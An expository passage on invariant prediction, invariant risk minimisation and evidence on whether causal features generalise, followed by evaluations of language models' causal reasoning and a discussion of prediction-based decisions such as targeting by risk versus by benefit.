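*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show pasture and most of camels show desert, so the model can do well by judging the background. It then fails on cows at the beach. Suppose the training photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on pasture in one country and 90% in the other. That difference is evidence that the link between cows and grass may not hold elsewhere. Developers usually shuffle their data together before training,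 which discards this evidence.

### Searching for stable relations

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical test. A set of features S is invariant if people with the same values of those features have the same distribution of outcomes in every setting:

P(Y | S = x) in setting e = P(Y | S = x) in setting f

This must hold for every pair of settings e and f and every value x that occurs in both. The full set of the outcome's direct causes is invariant under two main conditions. The settings may differ in any way that doesn't act directly on the outcome, and no hidden cause may affect both the outcome and its recorded causes.

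The method has three steps:

1. List every possible set of features, including the empty set.
2. Test whether each set's relation with the outcome differs between settings, and discard the set if it does.
3. Report only the features that belong to every remaining set.

If each test wrongly discards an invariant set at most 5% of the time, the method reports a false cause at most 5% of the time. The method reports only features that belong to every surviving set. The true set of causes survives in at least 95% of cases, and when it does, no feature outside it can be reported.

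Take the two regions from the subsidy example, where the share of certificate holders in B is 40% in one and 80% in the other. Suppose the records include family money and the ratings are accurate. The table shows how success rates in B change from the first region to the second:

| Features in the set | Training world | Family-money world |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone: 46% → 62% | Stable |
| Certificate | Stable | Holders: 70% → 50% |
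| Family money | Workers from other families: 33% → 58% | Stable |
| Both | Stable | Stable |

In the training world, the certificate belongs to both surviving sets, so the method identifies it as a cause. In the family-money world, the empty set survives, so the method identifies no causes. To identify family money as a cause, the employer would need a third region where family money differs. If 60% of B's workers there came from well-off families, the overall success rate would be 55%, so the empty set would no longer survive.

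In the favouritism world, the method would correctly report the certificate as a cause of good ratings, although it has no effect on performance.

Because the method is cautious, it often identifies no causes. Peters and colleagues simulated 100 scenarios and compared the method with six alternatives. It kept the rate of false reports to about 5%, while every alternative had a rate of 40% or more in some scenarios. But it was the best at finding exactly the right causes in only 23 scenarios, compared with 54 for one of the alternatives.

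Two random halves of the same dataset don't count as different settings, because they differ only by chance. Splitting the data by something the outcome affects can create false patterns. For example, the employer shouldn't treat promoted and unpromoted workers as two settings, because good ratings lead to promotion.

### A skill test and a group marker

Suppose half the workers in each of three settings succeed. The employer can predict who will succeed using a skill test, which workers pass or fail, and a marker showing whether they belong to group A or B. The marker is "right" when a worker from A succeeds or a worker from B fails.

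| | Setting 1 (training) | Setting 2 (training) | Setting 3 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill test is right | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Group marker is right | 90% | 80% | 10% |

A model trained on the first two settings together will follow the group marker, which is right 85% of the time on average. When the marker and the skill test disagree, the marker is right more often in both training settings. In setting 3, the model's accuracy falls to 10%. A model that used only the skill test would have been less accurate in training but would have stayed 75% accurate in setting 3.

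The employer could have anticipated this without seeing setting 3. Workers who pass the test succeed 75% of the time in both training settings, but workers from A succeed 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. The method of Peters and colleagues would discard the marker. It wouldn't report the skill test as a cause either, because the overall success rate is the same in every setting, so the method also accepts the empty set of predictors.

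### Training a model to be stable

Testing every set of features soon becomes impractical, since 20 features make more than a million sets. It also makes little sense for images, where no single pixel causes anything. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation, which makes the search for stable relations part of training.

The method divides a model into two parts. The first turns the input into a summary, and the second turns the summary into a prediction. Training looks for the summary that gives the lowest total error, provided that the same second part is the best possible one in every training setting. If the summary contains only the skill test, the best second part predicts 75% for workers who pass and 25% for the rest, in both settings. If the summary contains only the group marker, the best prediction for workers from A is 90% in setting 1 and 80% in setting 2,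 so no single second part is best in both.

This condition is hard to enforce exactly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. Training minimises the sum over settings of:

error in the setting + λ × (slope in the setting)²

The slope measures how quickly the error would change if every prediction moved slightly toward or away from 50%. If such a move would reduce the error in some setting, the penalty is above zero. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

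They tried this on images of handwritten digits, with the same percentages as in the example. The task was to tell low digits from high ones. The digit's shape agreed with the label 75% of the time, while its colour agreed 90% of the time in one training set, 80% in the other and 10% in the test set.

| Training method | Accuracy in training settings | Accuracy in new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
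| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The method removed most of the reliance on colour without anyone specifying that colour was the problem. But later work found that this success doesn't carry over well. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used a different colouring scheme and tried two ways of dividing the data into settings. The method did no better than ordinary training with either. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports clear failures when colour is the stable feature and shape is not.

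The penalty is one source of trouble. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) explains that it lets through some predictors that aren't invariant, and that training will prefer them if their error is lower. For example, suppose the skill test were right 90% of the time instead of 75%, and training used squared error. Consider a model that makes these predictions:

| | Passed the test | Failed the test |
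|---|---|---|
| Group A | 98% | 35% |
| Group B | 65% | 2% |

This model uses the group marker, but its penalty is zero in both training settings. Its predictions are too extreme for some workers and not extreme enough for others, so adjusting them all in the same way wouldn't help. Its average squared error in training is 0.067, compared with 0.090 for a model that uses only the skill test. In setting 3, its error rises to 0.191, while the skill-test model's stays at 0.090.

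A better penalty wouldn't fix all of the method's problems. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that even the original condition can allow a solution that uses only unstable features and has a lower training error than the best stable one. It also shows that, for more complex models, a predictor can come extremely close to meeting the method's aims and still do worse than chance in settings unlike the training ones.

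### When discrimination is the same everywhere

Now change one thing in the example. Suppose supervisors everywhere favour group A to the same degree, so that the group marker predicts their ratings correctly 80% of the time in all three settings. The skill test is still right 75% of the time. The best predictions from the two features together are:

| | Passed the test | Failed the test |
|---|---|---|
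| Group A | 92% | 57% |
| Group B | 43% | 8% |

A worker from group B who passes the test gets a lower prediction than a worker from group A who fails it. These predictions are equally accurate in every setting, so the group marker passes the invariance check. Invariant risk minimisation would also keep the marker, because using it lowers the error and adds no penalty.

This result is right in a narrow sense, because if supervisors respond to the group itself, group membership is a stable cause of the rating. But the employer can't learn from the test that the cause is prejudice or that the rating is a poor measure of performance. The marker would also pass if supervisors were fair but B's workers had equally poor access to schooling everywhere, and then it would only be a proxy for schooling.

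The employer needs a different kind of setting, one where the suspected source of the gap is missing, such as a site where supervisors rate work without knowing who did it. If the marker were right only 50% of the time there, prejudice in the ratings would be a likely explanation for its accuracy elsewhere.

Arjovsky and colleagues briefly suggest also using invariance for fairness by treating the groups themselves as settings. A model would then have to rely on features that have the same relationship to the outcome in each group. The certificate meets this requirement because 70% of holders in both A and B get good ratings. But the same table is consistent with the earlier example, in which supervisors mark down one in ten of B's successful workers, so this version can also miss discrimination.

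### Sixteen tasks with real data

These examples don't show how often causal features are more reliable in practice. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied this question using 16 prediction tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models in some settings and tested them in others. In the diabetes task, the settings were racial groups.

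They used published research and medical advice to sort the features. For diabetes, the categories included:

- Causal: education, past smoking, sex and marital status.
- Arguably causal: all of the above, plus features such as obesity and exercise, which affect diabetes but may also change because of it.
- Anti-causal, meaning that the outcome causes the feature: high blood pressure, heart disease and having health insurance.

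Models that used all the features had the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, both in the training settings and in new ones, allowing for statistical error. If causal relations were the most reliable, models that used only causal features should have been the most accurate in new settings. Models that used the arguably causal features were also more accurate in every task than models that used only the strictly causal ones.

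Nastl and Hardt measured how far accuracy fell between the training settings and the new ones, to check whether models with more features started out more accurate but lost more when conditions changed. The fall was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features in seven tasks. Causal features did better on this measure in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and only because the model predicted the most common outcome for almost everyone.

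The most surprising results came from the five tasks with anti-causal features. Used alone, these features did no better in the training settings than predicting the most common outcome for everyone, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in new settings. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new settings in all five tasks.

Nastl and Hardt also tested methods designed to find stable or causal relations. On the eight tasks where they could be run, invariant risk minimisation and four similar methods never improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. The method of Peters and colleagues was applied to six tasks and returned a cause in only one. Nastl and Hardt note that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the inventors of invariant risk minimisation, found something similar for images, where no method of this kind consistently beat ordinary training.

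Some features may be in the wrong category, so Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison after removing causal features one at a time, and tried 500 random sets of features per task. Removing a causal feature improved accuracy in new settings in only one task, which was predicting whether students would answer a question correctly. The removed feature was the skill that the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause of the answer.

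Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data like these, so they don't think their results contradict it. The theory assumes that the records include all the direct causes of the outcome, and that those causes produce it in the same way everywhere. Social scientists often find that a cause's effect varies from place to place. Smaller classes, for example, improved results much more in Tennessee than in California.

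The theory also guarantees only that causal features will do best in the worst case, when other features may change by any amount. Real changes are often smaller. In the skill-test example, the group marker predicts better than the test in any new setting where the marker is right more than 75% of the time. If settings differ only in how many people of each kind they contain, the best prediction for each kind of person stays the same, so using every feature does not make a model less accurate.

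The comparison also put the causal features at a disadvantage because there were so few of them. In two hospital tasks, Nastl and Hardt classed only 5 of 7,491 features as causal. Models with so little information had low accuracy even before they were tested in new settings. In 15 of the 16 tasks, models using the much larger set of arguably causal features lost about as much accuracy in new settings as models using all the features.

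The models with all features still may not have learned causes. A model that uses high blood pressure to detect diabetes may work well in a new population, but lowering someone's blood pressure won't necessarily prevent diabetes.

### Hidden common causes that shift

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for these results. They argue that a hidden cause of both the features and the outcome is often more common in one setting than in another. This difference changes the relation between a feature and the outcome, even if the feature itself causes the outcome.

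Suppose the training course raises everyone's chance of success by 20 percentage points. Region 1 has good schools, and few workers there take the course. Region 2 has poor schools, and most workers take the course to catch up. The records contain no information about schools.

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Both regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate holders | 200, of whom 160 succeed (80%) | 800, of whom 320 succeed (40%) | 1,000, of whom 480 succeed (48%) |
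| Workers without a certificate | 800, of whom 480 succeed (60%) | 200, of whom 40 succeed (20%) | 1,000, of whom 520 succeed (52%) |

A model trained on both regions together will learn that certificates go with slightly worse performance, even though they help in each region. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The invariance test fails too. Certificate holders succeed 80% of the time in one region and 40% in the other, so the test would discard the certificate even though it is a true cause.

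Reddy and colleagues created simulated data with this kind of reversal. Both ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation learned a relation in the wrong direction. When the researchers gave the model summary statistics about each setting, it learned the right direction. Predictions in new settings became more accurate when they added a feature that did not cause the outcome but carried information about the hidden cause. In our example, local house prices might be such a feature if they indicate the quality of the schools.

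They also measured accuracy on eight of the datasets that Nastl and Hardt had used. The average accuracy in new settings was:

| Model | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

For XGBoost and the neural network, nearly all the improvement came from adding the arguably causal features. Adding the remaining features improved XGBoost by 0.3 points and worsened the neural network by 0.5. These figures are averages over randomly chosen training options, so careful tuning might change the ranking.

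Shifting hidden causes are a plausible explanation, but the evidence for them in these datasets is indirect. Reddy and colleagues found that the relation between features and outcome differed between settings in all eight datasets. A hidden common cause would produce such differences, but so would a change in how the outcome is determined, such as new rules on who qualifies for food stamps. The size of the differences is also doubtful. Their measure can't exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome, yet they report values of about 2 for seven of the datasets.

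They also present a proof that, when a hidden common cause shifts, good prediction depends on learning how features relate to the outcome within each setting. When the features cause the outcome, the proof assumes that outcomes differ less between settings once the features are known. That isn't always true, since the two regions above differ by 28 points in overall success rates but by 40 points among workers with the same certificate status. The simulations support their argument better than the proof does.

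A group marker could help in the same way as house prices. If workers from B have mostly attended poor schools wherever they live, a model that uses the marker may be more accurate in a new region than one that uses only the certificate. An evaluator might then mistake an accurate stereotype for knowledge of what makes workers succeed. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that models may exploit sensitive information in this way, and limit their advice to cases where that isn't a concern.

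Using every feature can also reduce accuracy when hidden causes change. *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* (2026) warns that flexible models of the same family as XGBoost can fit patterns created by a hidden common cause, then lose accuracy when that cause changes. It proposes slowing the model's learning from patterns shared by many features, since a hidden cause that affects many features is likely to produce such patterns. Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, instead use one additional recorded variable to account for the hidden cause, and report better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks. According to Reddy and colleagues, this approach assumes that every value the hidden cause takes in the new setting also occurred in training.

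### What an evaluator can conclude

An evaluator can test a finished model in new settings without access to its internals, but needs recorded outcomes from those settings. If the certificate model stays accurate in several regions with different subsidies, that is good evidence that it will work in similar regions. Its accuracy is also evidence against the family-money world, but not against the favouritism world, because supervisors could be equally impressed by certificates in every region.

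Success in several new settings can be weak evidence that a model has learned causal structure if those settings all resemble the old one. A few neighbouring regions, for example, cover far less than the range of interventions that Richens and Everitt's theorem requires. The evaluator should therefore look for settings that differ in whatever might explain the model's success, such as family money, schooling or how supervisors rate people.

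The evaluator also needs enough data to detect a change. If the success rate among certificate holders fell from 70% to 60%, a comparison of 100 holders in each region would probably miss it, so finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that the relation is stable. Estimating a range for the change is more informative. The evaluator should do this separately for each group, because overall accuracy can stay steady while accuracy for a small group declines.

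When accuracy falls, the lender, hospital or employer shouldn't rely on the old estimates in the new setting. But the fall doesn't prove that the model had learned a stereotype or that its features have no causal effect. In the example with good and poor schools, the course helped everyone by the same amount, but a model that had learned the right success rates for region 1 would still have overestimated the success rate of certificate holders in region 2 by 40 points.

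## Testing whether language models reason about causes

An evaluator can ask a language model a causal question in plain words, such as whether a training course makes workers better at their jobs. But a correct answer is hard to interpret, because the model's training text includes reports of experiments, textbook explanations and people's opinions about what causes what. The model can state a cause without having inferred it, just as most people know that smoking causes cancer without having seen the data.

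### Causal parrots

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) uses altitude and temperature to show how a language model can pick up causal claims from text. Readings from many towns and mountains show that higher places are colder, but concluding that altitude lowers temperature takes further assumptions or an experiment. A model trained on an encyclopaedia that states this conclusion can repeat it. The paper calls this a "loop hole" in the causal hierarchy theorem, because the observations a language model learns from can themselves be statements about causes.

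"Causal Parrots: Large Language Models May Talk Causality But Are Not Causal" (Zečević et al., 2023) conjectures that language models answer causal questions correctly when their training text contained the relevant causal facts, and calls such models causal parrots. It also reports evidence that the models of the time were poor at repeating even those facts. A causal parrot repeats false claims as readily as true ones. This is a serious problem for questions about social groups, because people have written a great deal about why one group earns less or commits more crime than another, and much of it is wrong.

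Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues took a more hopeful view that same year in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*. Yu and Zhou write in *Caliper* (2026) that some researchers read GPT-4's large lead over smaller models as a sign that causal inference emerges as models grow, while others attributed it to more sophisticated pattern matching. The scores were consistent with both explanations because the test questions used everyday words, which larger models also know more about.

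The dispute matters for questions about cases nobody has written about, such as an employer's question about its own workforce, because the model has to reason to answer them. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a drug lowers blood pressure, as long as the answer is right.

### Knowing, calculating and discovering

Tests of "causal reasoning" measure at least three abilities, and a model can have one without the others. In the employer's case, they would be:

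| Ability | What the evaluator asks | What a good answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Causal knowledge | Does job training usually improve performance? | Recalling what people have found and written |
| Reasoning from a given graph | Family money affects both the certificate and success, and the certificate has no effect. What happens if everyone in B gets one? | Working out that B's success rate stays at 46% |
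| Discovery from data | Here are the employer's records. Does the course help? | Seeing that the records can't settle it, and saying what would |

A causal parrot could do well on the first question and fail the other two. A model could also answer the second perfectly and still have learned false explanations for why groups differ, because the evaluator supplied the graph for that question.

### Replacing the names with placeholders

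Many studies of the second ability use CLadder, a program that Jin, Chen and colleagues released in 2023. It generates yes-or-no questions on all three of Pearl's levels. Each question describes a causal graph in words and gives some probabilities. Yu and Zhou took questions about familiar topics and replaced the variable names, so "smoking" became X₁ and "cancer" became X₂, but kept the graph, the numbers and the correct answer the same. A model that reasons from the graph should do equally well on both versions.

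They also used two benchmarks of everyday causal reasoning, CRASS and e-CARE. These don't come with causal graphs, so there they replaced every noun. The average accuracy was:

| Benchmark | Small models, original → placeholders | Large models, original → placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| CLadder (questions about interventions) | 61.8% → 54.2% | 64.2% → 57.5% |
| CRASS | 74.8% → 47.8% | 91.6% → 62.0% |
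| e-CARE | 68.3% → 57.2% | 81.1% → 63.0% |

There were five small models and nine large ones, though the small-model averages for CRASS and e-CARE leave out one model that gave the same answer every time.

The drops on CRASS and e-CARE are the largest, but they are the least informative about reasoning. These benchmarks test causal knowledge, and replacing the nouns with placeholders removes the information needed to apply it. For example, a question might ask what would have happened if a glass had landed on a cushion instead of a stone floor. Nobody could answer it if placeholders replaced the glass, the cushion and the floor.

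CLadder's questions include all the information needed to answer them, so its smaller drop is more informative. In the small models, accuracy fell by 21 points on questions about vaccines and 12 on smoking, but rose by 9 on a story about water. This suggests the models relied partly on what they had learned about vaccines and smoking in training instead of the numbers in the question.

Yu and Zhou then repeated the test on CLadder questions that already used made-up words. Replacing those words with placeholders changed the small models' average accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. They take this as evidence that placeholders do not in themselves lower accuracy, but the evidence is weak because the models' accuracy had little room to fall. One model answered "no" to every intervention question, another answered "yes" to 92% of them, and the other three scored near chance.

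Some of the replacements also made the questions unclear. In one example, the text still describes "people who drink coffee", but the question is whether "X₂ coffee" will make an alarm more likely to ring, so the reader has to guess that X₂ means drinking.

The study's main limitation is that the models in all these comparisons had to answer at once, without writing out their working. Yu and Zhou separately tried two step-by-step prompts on the five small models, but one left nearly half of the answers unusable, and the other narrowed the gap mostly by lowering accuracy on the original questions. Nearly all the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the results don't cover the leading commercial systems. Worked examples substantially helped one model, Qwen2.5-14B, which got 72% of the placeholder questions right after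 seeing five example questions with answers, compared with 64% of the original questions without examples. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, lost only 3 points on CLadder and about 15 on each of the other benchmarks, although about a fifth of its answers were unusable.

### A benchmark that two numbers can solve

Newer models do far better on CLadder when they can reason first. For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used the program to generate 9,866 new questions. GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 93.5%. Since the questions were new, the models can't have memorised the answers.

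The models could still have learned patterns that the program builds into every question. One CLadder question says that an alarm rings for 42% of people who don't drink coffee and 66% of people who do. It then asks whether drinking coffee will increase the chance of the alarm ringing. The answer is yes because 66 is larger than 42, and it would be no if the question had asked about a decrease. Clarke and colleagues found that this comparison gives the right answer to nearly all questions of this type, including some that supply as many as seven probabilities.

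On a better question, comparing success rates would give the wrong answer. In the family-money world, a model that compared the 70% success rate of certificate holders with the 30% rate of other workers would wrongly say that the certificate helps.

To test how well such patterns alone could predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. Using only superficial features, such as the first two numbers, the length of the question and whether certain phrases appeared, it reached 87% accuracy. They also deleted the causal graph and the background information from the questions, which lowered the accuracy of five leading models by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted some or all of the probabilities, making the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

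Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely seen CLadder questions in training and learned the shortcuts. That is possible, since copies of the benchmark are all over the internet. But a model that understood causes could also do well without the graph. If nothing influences both coffee drinking and the alarm, comparing the two rates is the correct method, and a reader without the graph might reasonably assume that nothing does. The results for particular types of question also fit the shortcut explanation poorly:

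| | All questions | Collider questions | Counterfactuals without chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 100% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 69.7% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning | 84.4% | 73.1% | 72.2% |

The collider questions are about two separate causes of the same effect. Because of how the program works, the answer depends only on whether the question says "affect" or "not affect". A model that had learned CLadder's patterns should do best on these questions, but GPT-5.6 Sol gets almost a third of them wrong. The last column covers questions about what would have happened in a system with fixed rules and no randomness. The forest does no better than chance on these, while both models get over 93% right when they reason first. The models may be using patterns that the forest didn't have, but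 the patterns Clarke and colleagues gave the forest don't explain these scores.

Small changes in wording can also change the models' answers. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question made GPT-5.2 go from always right to almost always wrong. The question asked for an overall probability, which takes arithmetic but no causal reasoning. GPT-5.2 answers 75% of such questions correctly when it responds immediately and 99% when it reasons first, so its sensitivity to wording may have more to do with responding immediately than with how it handles causes.

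Results on a second benchmark, CounterBench, were more troubling. GPT-5.5 scored about 50% on its yes-or-no questions even with reasoning, while the random forest reached 79%. But scores seem to depend heavily on the test conditions. The open model Olmo-3.1-32B also scored 50% in this study, but Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, measured 68% for it on the same benchmark. They consider CounterBench's questions ambiguous, and found problems with 8 of 50 CLadder questions they checked by hand. Neither benchmark is good enough for a score, high or low, to prove whether a model can reason about causes.

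### Better evidence of ability

One way to rule out recall is to ask about causes that a model couldn't already know. In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with passages that describe a cause and its effect. They kept a cause-effect pair only if three leading models, shown the two events without the passage, all found no causal link between them. Each of the 4,145 passages had three multiple-choice questions, about what caused something, what a new action would do, and what would have happened if the past had been different.

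| | Finding the cause | Predicting an action's effect | Imagining a different past |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| Guessing | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Memory of the causal facts cannot easily explain these scores. However, the scores drop on harder questions, where Li and colleagues found that models tended to stop following the passage. The test measures how well a model reads and extends an account of causes, not how well it works out causes from data.

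Training studies test whether a model can learn a method that carries over to new problems. Dai and colleagues generated 66,603 practice examples covering 18 kinds of question, and wrote them as formulas, code or stories. They first found that 58% of their intervention and counterfactual questions needed no causal calculation, since an ordinary comparison of rates gave the same answer. They reduced this share to 38% so that models would be less likely to learn the comparison instead.

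After training, the small model Qwen3-8B improved from 25% to 53% on new questions of the same kinds. Its average score on seven existing benchmarks not used in its training rose from 60 to 69 out of 100. Its score rose from 33 to 42.5 on one of these, Corr2Cause, which tests whether models can identify the causal conclusions that follow from a list of correlations. The seven include CLadder and CounterBench, so some of the gain might come from shortcuts that the benchmarks share. But the model's score also rose from 60 to 80 on predicting how changes to a computer program would alter the program's output.

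In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write small programs that simulate causal systems, adding one variable at a time and giving the variables meaningless four-letter names. Running a program gives the correct answer to any question about the system. Models trained on these simulators improved on medical questions they hadn't seen and on outside benchmarks. Because the names were meaningless, nothing the models had read about the variables could have helped them during training. This is good evidence that models can learn a general way of tracing causes through a known system.

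### Agents that run experiments

Neither the employer nor a language model can tell from the employer's records which of the three worlds the employer is in, so a capable model would ask for an experiment. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests whether current models can choose useful experiments. In its main test, the output of a system such as a greenhouse or hospital ward has dropped. The model can measure the system, change any of about 25 controls and analyse the results with code. It must recommend a fix after at most 15 experiments.

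The names and the story are realistic, but Chen and colleagues assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so a model that assumed more fertiliser helps plants would often be wrong. They simulated each recommendation and passed it if it achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement.

GPT-6 Astra found a working fix in 53% of cases. Its success rate was 78% when one control raised the reported outcome without improving the real one, which is how certificates could mislead the employer in the favouritism world. The rate was 56% when the correlation pointed in the wrong direction, and only 6% when two independent causes each needed a fix. Chen and colleagues also asked the models to explain the causes. GPT-6 Astra got both the fix and the explanation right in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%.

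A simple script ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome, then tested them. It found a working fix in 51% of cases, almost as many as the best model. GPT-6 Astra's judgement therefore added little to basic trial and error, except in explaining the causes, which the script did poorly. This doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra merely followed correlations, because the script ran experiments too.

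Some of the failures came from poor record-keeping. The models normally had access only to the latest result and their own notes. When GPT-6 Astra had access to the whole history, its share of fully correct answers rose from 41% to 56%. In a second test, where the question specifies which effect or decision to investigate, the same model scored 77% with one way of organising its work and 41% with another. An evaluator who tried only one set-up could therefore badly underestimate a model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94% on the second test, compared with 49% when guessing without data.

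Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, propose a different kind of agent. A separate program keeps a list of possible causal graphs, uses a language model to predict what each of several interventions would do, and drops the graphs that disagree with the predictions. But the interventions are imaginary, and in the paper's opening example two graphs produce the same correlations, so a model given only those correlations cannot determine what the intervention would do. Also, every correct answer in the larger of the two benchmarks is "no", so a program that always output "no" would get a perfect score.

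### When the correct answer contradicts a stereotype

None of these tests shows what happens when causal evidence conflicts with a social stereotype. CLadder comes close because it includes questions whose causal relations defy common sense. GPT-5.5 answered 95% of them correctly, about the same as for ordinary questions, but these questions too may be answerable just by comparing two numbers.

Some studies examine how models explain differences between people. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) asked models whether a person's success or failure in a story was due to ability and effort or to outside causes such as luck. The models tended to give members of marginalised groups less credit for success and more blame for failure. This shows unequal treatment, but the models' explanations can't be checked for accuracy because the stories have no correct causal answer.

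Xie, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *BiasCause*, had four models from 2024 answer questions about social groups and draw the causal graph behind each answer. One question asks who is more likely to be the primary caregiver for elderly parents. The expected answer is that this is undetermined, and the best model gave acceptable answers to only 14% of such questions. But a model that answers "women" may be reporting an accurate base rate. Xie and colleagues also count a graph as biased if it has any path from a group to outcomes such as access to education. If belonging to B does keep people off the training course, a correct graph would be counted as biased. The test measures whether models avoid certain statements about groups, which may be desirable, but not whether they get the causes right.

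Published tests in which a causal fact contradicts a stereotype seem to be rare or missing, but an evaluator could build one. Suppose women and men operate machines in a factory, with these fault rates:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share of shifts on worn machines | 80% | 20% |
| Faults on worn machines | 18% | 20% |
| Faults on good machines | 8% | 10% |
| Faults overall | 16% | 12% |

The model must predict whether faults would rise or fall if men took over the women's shifts. If managers give women the worn machines, the men would inherit them, and faults would rise to 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%. If everyone starts with a good machine and careless handling wears it out, the men would wear out fewer, and faults would fall to 12%. The observed data are the same in both cases, so the answer depends on the causal explanation. The employer could also make this change in practice, so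 the question doesn't require imagining the same person with a different sex.

Next, the evaluator swaps the words "women" and "men" throughout. This gives four versions, which can be set against the stereotype that men are better with machines:

| Who has more worn machines | Why | Correct answer if the other group takes over | Answer the stereotype suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Managers' choice | Faults rise | Faults fall |
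| Women | Handling | Faults fall | Faults fall |
| Men | Managers' choice | Faults rise | Faults rise |
| Men | Handling | Faults fall | Faults rise |

A model that follows the stereotype gets two of the four right, and so does one that only compares overall fault rates. If a model scores 95% on the versions that agree with the stereotype and 70% on the others, the 25-point difference is evidence that the stereotype interferes with its reasoning. If it scores about 50% on both, it probably can't do the calculation, and the test can't show whether the stereotype affects its reasoning. Replacing the two groups with placeholders would show how well the model reasons when no stereotype applies.

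The evaluator should vary the jobs, groups and numbers, and let the models reason before they answer. Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping the question generator private and training a simple model, such as a random forest, on its questions for comparison. If the simple model does well, or if deleting the explanation for the worn machines hardly lowers a language model's score, the questions contain a shortcut.

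The same idea would work for discovery from data. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) adapts a psychology task in which people judge from a series of cases whether one thing causes another. An evaluator could show a model equal success rates for two groups and see whether it still reports an effect where a stereotype predicts one. In a simulated factory like that of Chen and colleagues, an agent could assign machines at random before deciding why one group has more faults. If it skipped that experiment more often when the records matched a stereotype, the stereotype would be affecting which evidence it looks for.

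## Checking what happens when predictions are acted on

Employers, schools and courts use predictions to decide whom to hire, help or detain. These decisions can change the predicted outcomes and determine which outcomes are recorded and used to train the next model. An evaluator therefore has to examine the decisions people make with the predictions and the results of those decisions, as well as the predictions themselves.

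### When a forecast is enough

Liu and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work to explain when prediction alone is enough for a good decision. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather and everyone knows what an umbrella does in the rain. It also doesn't matter why the forecast works. If somebody's knee reliably aches before a storm, they can use the ache to decide whether to carry an umbrella, even though it doesn't cause the rain.

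A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug is in a different position, because the decision affects the patient's outcome. The doctor needs to compare what would happen with the drug and without it, but the records show only one of these outcomes for each patient.

Some social programmes resemble the umbrella example. Researchers in Los Angeles County used records from public services to predict who would become homeless, so that those people could receive cash. An accurate prediction is enough to choose the recipients if the money prevents homelessness for nearly everyone who would otherwise lose their home, but not if it helps some people much more than others.

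### Choosing people by risk or by benefit

Suppose the employer can pay for 100 places on the training course and has 300 workers without a certificate. In this version of the example, the course helps some workers more than others:

| Workers | Number | Succeed without the course | Succeed with the course | Extra successes if they get all 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling | 100 | 10% | 15% | 5 |
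| Average | 100 | 40% | 70% | 30 |
| Strong | 100 | 80% | 85% | 5 |

An employer that targets by risk ranks workers by their chance of failing without the course. It will train the struggling workers and gain 5 successes. An employer that targets by benefit ranks them by the difference the course makes:

benefit = P(success | x, do(course)) − P(success | x, do(no course))

It will train the average workers and gain 30. Choosing workers at random would gain about 13, so targeting by risk does worse than random choice here, even though every risk estimate is exactly right.

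A model trained on ordinary records may not estimate the risk correctly either. It can underestimate the risk for people who received extra help in the past, like the asthma patients in the pneumonia records. Liu and colleagues also cite a warning by Koepke and Robinson about "zombie predictions", which overestimate defendants' risk because they don't account for recent reforms that have lowered it.

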